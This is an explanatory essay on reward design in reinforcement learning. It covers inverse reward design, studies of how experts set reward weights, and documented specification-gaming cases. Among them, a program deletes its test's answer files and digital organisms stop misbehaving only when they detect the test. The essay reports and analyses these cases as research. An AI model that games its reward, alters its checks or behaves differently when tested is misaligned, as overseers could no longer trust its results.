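A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls the extreme case "blindness to success", in which the robot ignores its goal and stays in places it judges to be safe. A robot that is averse enough to uncertainty might choose an action that is certainly harmful over one that is probably good.

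Penalising every change to the environment has a similar problem. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that a robot asked for coffee might buy coffee instead of making it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine.

The most promising reply is to ask questions, so that the robot need only be cautious until it gets an answer. But Mindermann and colleagues admit that their questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. Liampas therefore has the robot ask about new environments as it encounters them. In one simulation, each batch of maps introduced features that earlier maps had lacked, and two questions per batch were enough to learn their weights. The cautious planner earned much less than the best possible return while the system was uncertain, but this gap closed as the answers came in. However, someone has to answer each question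 separately for every map in the batch, and in this simulation, too, a program supplied the answers.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raises a separate worry that a system that guesses what people mean may be harder to predict than one that does exactly what they typed. Hadfield-Menell replies that in complex settings "often predictable means predictably bad". He adds that the designer still chooses what the robot falls back on when it is very unsure, so its behaviour in those cases can be predictable.

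### Mistakes the model doesn't expect

Inverse reward design replaces the assumption that the written reward is correct with an assumption about how designers go wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make random errors but are more likely to choose better rewards. They acknowledge that real errors may be systematic, and experts do sometimes write rewards that work only in the setting where they tested them.

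The model handles that error well because it doesn't rely on the reward outside the training setting. It handles errors inside that setting much less well, because it is based on the assumption that the designer approves of what the robot did there. If she watches the tests on video and doesn't notice that the robot is pressing too hard on a patient's arm, the model will treat her reward as evidence that she doesn't mind.

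The software can also be wrong about which rewards the designer could have written. Suppose the designer in the original house can't detect broken vases, so she can't penalise them, and the robot takes the short route. If the software assumes that she could have chosen any of the four penalties, it gives a penalty of 0 a probability of about 50%, 3 about 37%, 5 about 14%, and 50 almost nothing. It wrongly treats her inability to penalise broken vases as evidence that she doesn't mind them. Researchers call this choice set misspecification, and *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes experiments that include this case, in which the robot assumes the designer could have chosen the best option when she couldn't.

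One response is to learn how people err instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) investigates this approach for human biases in general and the further assumptions it would need.

The candidates also have to include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three will express what the designer wants. In related work on robots that learn from human orders, Hadfield-Menell found that irrelevant features did little lasting harm because the robot eventually ruled them out. Missing features, however, could leave it "confidently wrong". Giving the software too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few, although more features mean more uncertainty and more questions for the designer.

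## Whether experts choose weights that say what they mean

Inverse reward design works only if designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments where they test them. Researchers have checked this by examining published rewards and by watching experts write new ones, and they found serious faults in most of the rewards. But other experiments suggest that some weights can be far off without causing harm.

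### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the reward functions closely. They tried to estimate the total reward each function would give a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. One function couldn't be compared because the car in its task apparently couldn't crash. Of the other nine, seven gave the car that crashes a higher total, though almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked.

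One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Without the game, the count is six out of eight.

In 2020, for example, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde used a reward for driving around a simulated town that gave the car up to 1 point every tenth of a second for driving at the right speed and took away 1 point for a crash. A tenth of a second of good driving was therefore enough to offset the crash penalty. Knox and colleagues estimate that a completed one-kilometre trip earned 1,200 points, a trip with a crash halfway earned 599, and a parked car earned 25.

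An agent with this reward has no reason to crash on purpose. A completed trip earns twice as much as one that ends in a crash, because a crash stops the car from collecting more points. The fault matters when the car can't drive safely, for example in thick fog. A sensible driver would stay at home, but the car would earn more by setting out.

### How much risk a reward accepts

The other two rewards did rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash would have to be before the car did better to stay parked. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking earn the same on average:

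G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose the total reward is 10 for a successful trip, −5 for a parked car and −10 for a crash. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and parking have the same expected reward when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25. Driving therefore earns more than parking as long as more than one trip in four succeeds, even with nearly three crashes for every safe arrival. If each trip is a kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 0.83 kilometres.

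One of the two rewards was for crossing a road junction. The car earned 1 for getting across, lost 10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second it took. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing was worth 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time ran out −1. Trying to cross and waiting are worth the same when 83% of crossings succeed, so a car that crashed on 16% of its crossings would still do slightly better than one that waited.

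For comparison, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from driving over the legal alcohol limit. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as that.

These figures are rough, since the researchers had to assume trip lengths and speeds. A junction is also more dangerous per metre than an average road. But these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

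### Why the penalties were so small

The small penalties may come from tuning by trial and error, which all eight teams that described their process used. An untrained car crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may learn not to move. A designer who sees this will probably lower the penalty. The final penalty then depends on how well the car could drive during training, which has little to do with how bad a crash is.

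Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves.

An experiment in *Trajectory First* (2025) supports the first suggestion. The researchers greatly increased the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to press a button. With an existing training method, the robot avoided touching the button. When training began from movements that already earned a high reward, every policy learned to press it.

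Designers also have to compare things with no common unit, such as minutes and injuries. Knox and colleagues propose measuring everything in money. For instance, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. A designer who uses such figures doesn't have to guess the weight, though people may dispute the valuation.

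Some faults lie in the features, and no choice of weights can correct them. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to how much of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

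In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and their co-authors gave 30 experts a far simpler problem than driving. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid, with food and water in different corners. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

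The experts chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. Each had an hour, and the ten whose agents scored highest won a $10 bonus. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning.

With the food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards encoded the task, meaning that the best policy for the reward also got the best score. With the food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% failed. At least 11 experts therefore wrote a reward that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, even though the researchers had asked for a reward that worked in any layout. Inverse reward design allows for this kind of error.

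The simplest reward was the score itself, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added some form of shaping.

### Why one agent drinks for ever

One participant chose these numbers, which the researchers write as [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

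The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, and being both is worst. The participant also thought it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, which makes some sense because a thirsty agent can't eat.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent has just had a drink and by luck reaches the food before it gets thirsty again. It then eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, and walks back to the water.

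| What the agent does | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eats until it becomes thirsty | 10 | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1.0 = −9 |
| **Whole trip** | **28** | **2.35** |
| **Stays at the water and drinks** | **28** | **28 × 0.3 = 8.4** |

Drinking earns more than three times as much as a lucky trip. If the agent can become thirsty between drinks, drinking earns about 4.8, still twice as much as the trip. Most trips aren't lucky, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food. If the score were the reward, a lucky trip would earn 10 and drinking would earn nothing.

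The participant had judged how good each state was on its own, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. A small reward it can collect on every step may add up to more than a large one it has to walk for. Booth and colleagues recorded what the experts said as they worked and found that 83% chose numbers by ranking states, as this participant did. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits each state. One of them realised that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

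The researchers concluded that this way of thinking was the main reason rewards failed to encode the task. Knox and Stone had earlier found the same habit in non-experts who gave an agent feedback as it learned.

The study's participants were mostly students and had only an hour, much less than a real project allows, but their task had just four weights and an exact measure of success. The driving teams had more time but a much harder problem, and most of their rewards had a similar fault. A small reward for every moment of driving added up to far more than the penalty for a crash.

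### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works well for one learner works well for another. They gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each, ranked the rewards by the agents' scores during training, and repeated the process with different settings of the same algorithm.

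Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Rankings under different discount factors had correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and rankings under different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. Even at 0.12, a reward that ranks above another under the first setting has only about a 56% chance of ranking above it under the second, ignoring ties. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

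Many of the 5,196 rewards were ones no designer would pick, so the researchers ran a second test on 107 rewards that the experts had written and that encoded the task in the easy layouts. Across four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the score itself.

Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert abandoned a reward that kept the agent free of hunger for about 138,000 training steps in favour of one that managed about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

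The researchers call this overfitting, because the expert has fitted the reward to one learner. The threshold was fairly low, at 20,000 steps out of a million. The test also did not account for the algorithm the expert had chosen, so the final reward may well have been the best for that algorithm. The result matters most to people who reuse a published reward with a different algorithm or use it to compare several algorithms.

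### When the exact weight hardly matters

A study of simulated arm movements is more encouraging. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies, most of them for a model arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the distance between finger and button, and in some versions a penalty for effort.

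Without the effort penalty, the researchers found hardly any difference between distance weights from 0.1 to 10. (They describe this range as three orders of magnitude, but the values they list span two.) Any bonus from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate, although the largest took about twice as long to train as a bonus of 8. With a bonus of 0.25 or less, the arm usually reached for the button but failed to press it.

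The arm's behaviour was much more sensitive to the weight on the effort penalty. With three of the four ways of measuring effort, a weight above 10 made the arm fail the task or press only the nearest button. The distance weight also began to matter, because it had to be large enough to outweigh the effort penalty for moving.

The difference probably arises because distance and bonus both favour moving toward a button, which the arm has to do before it can press it. Changing the balance between them therefore rarely changes the best policy. Effort favours staying still, since an arm that never moves makes no effort. The delivery robot's weights follow a similar pattern. Any vase penalty above 4 makes the robot take the long way round, but a small cut in the delivery reward can make it stand still.

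How often the agent collects a reward also matters. In another task, the finger had to follow a moving target, and the agent earned the bonus on every step the finger spent inside it. A bonus of 8 made the arm less accurate, while values from 0.125 to 1 worked well. Selder and colleagues think this is because the repeated bonus adds up to a much larger total.

They recommend starting with a distance penalty and a bonus, and adding an effort penalty only if the movements are unstable. When they followed this advice on a typing task, the arm's error rate fell below 10% after 2 million training steps. An earlier method had needed 5 million steps and two stages of training.

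Success rates can miss differences in behaviour, however. Some of the arms hit the red button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts. The researchers also had to train hundreds of policies to find out which weights were safe to guess, and training one can take 12 to 72 hours.

A weight that is safe in one set-up may not be safe in another. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) describes software that nudges an already trained robot towards a preferred route, using a weight to balance that preference against the task. A weight of 1 was the best fixed choice when the nudges were small, but performance with that weight dropped to 55.6% when the nudges were four times as large. A weight of 0.1 worked with the large nudges but did worse than a weight of 1 with the small ones.

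### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

Designers can catch some of these mistakes before they train anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank several examples of behaviour and then check whether the reward puts them in the same order. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is a version of Kendall's rank correlation:

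score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

In Knox's example, a car earns 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This reward ranks a driver who crashes on one trip in ten above the parked car, but most people would rank the parked car higher. The four options (a safe trip, the risky driver, the parked car and a certain crash) make six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the human ranking on five pairs and differs on one, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

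Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't affect the score. Adding a potential-based bonus doesn't affect it either, as long as all the examples start from the same situation.

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry agent. Participants could see a ranking of 12 recordings, which the researchers had produced from the agent's true score as a stand-in for an expert's opinion. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% if they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also found the work easier with the coefficient and took less time on average, but the difference in time was not statistically significant and leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the recordings.

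### Tuning eight weights for a lander

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. All of them saw the total reward that their weights gave to each of 30 recorded flights, and which flight in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five. The difference is only just statistically significant.

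Individual results varied widely. Four of the five people who could not see the coefficient produced agents that never landed on the pad, while the fifth produced one that almost always did. Some weights had the wrong sign. Two participants, including one who could see the coefficient, rewarded the craft for moving away from the pad, and a third gave it 20 points for crashing.

The table compares three participants. A negative weight on distance or tilt rewards the craft for reducing it.

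| Feature | First participant | Second participant | Third participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pad | −1 | −1 | −2,000 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 | −10 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Coefficient | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Landed on the pad | 0% | 100% | 99% |

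The first two sets of weights look almost the same, but the agent trained with the first never landed on the pad, while the agent trained with the second always did. The third set looks completely different from the second and worked just as well.

The penalty for using the engines may explain this. Seven of the 11 participants both rewarded approaching the pad and penalised crashing. Four set the engine penalties at no more than a hundredth of the distance weight, and their agents landed on the pad at least 99% of the time. One set the larger engine penalty at a fortieth of the distance weight, and the agent succeeded 60% of the time. The other two set it at a tenth or more, and their agents never succeeded. The participants' other weights also differed, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the results for effort in the arm study.

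The failure in the table had the highest coefficient of the three, so the coefficient did not identify it. Another participant rewarded only safe landings and got a coefficient of 0.73, but the agent reached the pad just 17% of the time. A reward can rank finished flights well and still give an untrained agent too little guidance.

Tuning by hand was also slow, taking an average of 44 changes with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a program that adjusts the weights to match the expert's preferences as closely as possible. From 148 comparisons, it found weights with an average success rate of 70%. The simulator's own hand-set reward reached 100%, so experts can evidently choose good weights for this task.

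The coefficient also depends on which behaviours the person ranks. The researchers recommend a varied set, because a reward may order familiar behaviours correctly but order others incorrectly.

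## Documented cases of behaviour the designers did not intend

A person can only rank behaviour that someone has recorded or imagined, and trained agents often do something else. In some documented cases, the agent could collect the same bonus repeatedly. In others, the reward measured only part of what the designer wanted, or the agent gained reward by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

### Bonuses an agent can collect repeatedly

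The best-known case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a motorboat racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route and earn no points directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race.

The trained boat found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

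A boat can hit more targets by circling where they reappear than by finishing the race, because one trip round the course passes a limited number of them. Suppose the course has 40 targets and the race ends at the finish line. A boat that circles every ten seconds and hits three reappearing targets each time exceeds 40 hits on its fourteenth circle, after less than two and a half minutes.

OpenAI suggested several remedies but reported no tests of them. The agent could learn from demonstrations by people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or from a little human feedback on its attempts. It could also learn a "common sense" reward from many similar games. OpenAI warned that this last idea could fail, because an agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might also treat it as minor when the stakes are higher.

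*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, attributes the boat's behaviour to poorly designed reward shaping. The targets work like a shaping bonus, but OpenAI hadn't added them. They were part of a game made for people, most of whom already understood that the point was to win the race.

The circling bicycle is an earlier case, from Randløv and Alstrøm's (1998) *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They first taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. While it learned to balance, its only reward was a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

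The circling began because driving towards the goal earned a reward and driving away carried no penalty. A bicycle on a circular path approaches the goal about half the time, so every lap added to the total reward. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable on a bicycle, which made this a fairly safe way to collect the reward.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move costs 1 except the last, which earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three earlier moves towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back costs 1, so the agent can profit by going back and forth, like the delivery robot at the doorway. Whether that beats arriving depends on the discount factor:

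| Discount factor | Going straight to the goal | Going back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 103 | 54 |
| 0.999 | 106 | 504 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would ride to the goal, and its designer might conclude that the bonus was harmless. If someone later raised the factor to 0.999 to make the agent plan further ahead, it would no longer reach the goal.

Klassen's repair is potential-based shaping, which here means charging 3 for each step back.

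### Measures that miss part of the goal

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, so the researchers added smaller rewards for earlier stages:

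| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The designers expected the arm to earn the second reward only by grasping the brick, since a brick can't stay in the air unsupported. But in one version the program measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the reward by flipping the brick over instead. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

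The table lists the reward for a grasp as a fixed bonus for passing a height threshold, so raising that face further did not increase the reward. This explains why the arm didn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one. Krakovna and colleagues also give the usual account, in which the reward is the height of the face, but that reward would have favoured stacking the brick.

The fixed bonus also suggests that flipping wasn't the best policy, if the flawed version used the same values. An arm that flips the brick by step 30 earns 0.25 on each of the remaining 120 steps, a total of 30. An arm that takes until step 80 to stack the bricks earns 70 from the stack alone. Flipping was probably just much easier to discover. The boat is different because circling scored higher than finishing the race, so better training would only have made it better at circling.

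Popov and colleagues had a similar problem when the arm held the brick but wouldn't stack it. The reward for holding the brick stopped before the reward for stacking began. If the gap lasted ten steps, the arm would lose 2.5 in reward during the gap and regain it within four steps of stacking the bricks, but an agent that has never stacked anything has experienced only the loss.

A fuller set of intermediate rewards worked, with the reward rising gradually from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards the other one. The researchers also tried starting attempts partway through the task, from points an already trained controller had reached. This let the arm learn from the original reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, without a separate test for a grasp that could go wrong. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

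Designers who score only the final result can make the same kind of mistake. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms randomly change copies of candidate designs, score each copy with a fitness function and breed from the best. Its organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors.

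The anecdotes fall into four categories: fitness functions that failed to express the researcher's aim, searches that exposed bugs, valid solutions that exceeded the researcher's expectations, and results that resembled living things.

In one experiment from the first category, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled over, which swung the foot into the air.

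The table gives three more examples from the collection.

| Task | What the researchers scored | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move across land | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Let each creature settle before scoring it |
| Fix a program that sorts numbers | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Change the test |
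| Learn which foods are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ate every second item, because food and poison alternated | Present the items in random order |

In each example, the researchers assumed something they didn't think to state, for instance that a sorted list should contain the original numbers.

### Flaws in the simulator

A score can express the goal well and still fail if the simulated world behaves differently from the real one. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures that swam through simulated water. Some moved at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

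His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. The errors are small for slow movements but can add energy to fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, a standard calculation shows that each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. If a step lasts a hundredth of a second, the weight gains about 0.4% per step at one bounce per second and 39% at ten. A twitching creature could use this kind of error as a free source of power. Sims fixed the fault, and the creatures went on to evolve physically possible ways of moving.

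Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator pushed them back up, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers set a minimum robot size, increased damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

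In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the braking pressure on a cable that the plane hooks. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the plane and pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

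Krakovna and colleagues argue that cases involving simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because the underlying fault is a false assumption, and designers make those about the real world too. For instance, someone who builds a system to direct traffic may assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

Lehman and colleagues include an example with real hardware. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a computer chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations the chip did this perfectly, but its performance got worse when Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. The circuit depended on electromagnetic effects between components that he had assumed were irrelevant. It also worked only at his laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of that particular chip.

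### Interfering with the test

A designer may also assume that the agent can't affect the test itself. This assumption failed for GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution. Researchers scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. The test then had nothing to compare outputs against, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

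Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied faster outside it. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment. The next organisms randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

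Krakovna and colleagues call it reward tampering when an agent changes the record of what people want. Outside a simulation, that record may be a computer file or the preferences in someone's head. A navigation system rewarded for satisfying its users could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving them good directions.

### When a surprise is welcome

Some surprises are what a designer hopes for. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished human experts and proved pivotal.

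Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped brick on the same spectrum. In their view, the same kind of search produced both, and they differ in whether the specification was right. A Go program's reward measures winning, which is what its designers want. The robot arm's designers wanted a stack of bricks, but part of its reward depended on the height of one point on a brick.

Lehman and colleagues use a standard definition of creativity, which requires a result to be original and effective. A program can meet this definition without intentions. But whether a result is effective depends on its purpose. Falling over was an effective way for the creatures to get a high score, but it didn't help anyone who wanted to study walking.

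One of the collection's legitimate surprises came from a project on robots that could keep walking after being damaged. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each of a robot's six feet touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was useful because the researchers wanted as many different gaits as possible, but they would probably have called it a failure if the robot had been carrying a camera on its back.

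In another case, digital organisms had to follow a trail of food and lost points for leaving it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. This looks much like the networks' strategy of eating every second item, since both relied on a regularity in the test. A fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length. Lehman and colleagues call the counter an elegant solution but class the networks among the failures, mainly because the researchers working with the networks were trying to study learning.

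Krakovna and colleagues admit there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. Their explanation of the cause is sound, but it gives a designer little help in advance, because the surprise is often the first sign that the specification was wrong.

It helps to check the behaviour without using the reward. Randløv describes a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro that handled one opening position differently from the experts. When people worked out the probabilities for both strategies, they found that the program's was better. Calculating the braking force by hand would have been a similar check on Feldt's landing software.

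Whether unintended behaviour is welcome can also depend on the purpose of the experiment. Researchers at the University of Freiburg trained an agent to play the arcade game Q\*bert, and it found an unknown bug that let it collect points without moving on to the next level. It scored nearly a million, when the previous best for such agents was about 24,000. Krakovna and colleagues argue that if the aim is to test whether an algorithm can maximise a score, it doesn't matter whether the agent uses a loophole, which would make the boat in the lagoon a success too.

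### How common such cases are

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. Their experience may well support that, but their anecdotes can't show how common surprises are, because they chose 32 of the most striking stories people volunteered and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. They suggest surveying researchers next. DeepMind's list, which had about 60 examples in 2020, can't show how common such behaviour is either. It also draws on earlier lists, so the same story can appear in several collections.

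The collections probably miss many cases as well. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the fault, run the experiment again and publish only the final version. The collections also leave out behaviour that nobody noticed, and some faults, such as excessive force, are hard to see on video.

Experiments that examine every reward or policy in a set, such as the study of experts and the hungry agent, give better evidence of how often unintended behaviour occurs. But they cover only a few simulated tasks, so they don't give a general rate either.

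Retelling can also change the details, as happened with the Lego brick. The AI Incident Database includes the CoastRunners boat and lists its risk timing as "post-deployment", although OpenAI was only running an experiment with a video game. Counting such entries without reading them can therefore give a misleading estimate of how often AI systems cause harm.

The cases are much stronger as evidence of what is possible. The boat-racing case alone shows that an agent can beat human scores without finishing the race. Different teams using different algorithms have seen similar failures over more than two decades.

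### Whether "gaming" is the right word

The term "specification gaming" suggests that the agent did something underhand, and Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent to a student who copies someone else's homework. But the student knows that the teacher wanted them to learn the material, whereas the boat was trained only on the score, and nothing in its training indicated that the game was supposed to be a race. On this view, the mistake was the designer's, because the agent did what it was trained to do.

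William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and a group of physicists supplied the formula for the energy. The search put all the atoms in the same place. When the physicists asked why his algorithm had broken the laws of physics, his team asked in reply why the physicists' model had allowed it. After the model was corrected, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

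Krakovna and colleagues agree with the objection on the main point, attributing these behaviours to errors in specifying the task and not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk in the boat's case. OpenAI's title places the fault in the reward function, which the designer can fix.

Designers can be blamed too much for these loopholes. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes a loophole look obvious once someone has found it. Even the original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version of the game, didn't know about the bug the agent found. Researchers get better at predicting such problems with experience, but they still run into them when they try a new simulation.

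A problem also doesn't have to be fixed where it arose. Inverse reward design, for example, changes the agent instead of expecting designers to stop making mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues likewise ask whether agents could correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

"Gaming" is still a useful name for scoring high while missing the goal, as long as it doesn't imply a motive. The comparison with a dishonest student is more apt for language-model agents, which can often describe what the designer wanted.

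## Whether stronger agents make a flawed reward worse

A stronger agent can make a flawed reward either more or less harmful. More training would probably have made the boat better at circling the lagoon, but it would probably have led the robot arm to stack the brick instead of flipping it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) predicted that specification gaming would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. One reason it gave was Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure that normally rises and falls with the goal may stop doing so once an agent tries to maximise the measure.

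Suppose the delivery robot's owner values a vase at 50 steps, but the designer's reward leaves vases out. The long route follows a wide hallway, so the robot finds that route first.

| What the robot has learned to do | Return under the written reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |
| Take the long route | 2 | 2 |
| Take the short route and break the vase | 6 | −44 |

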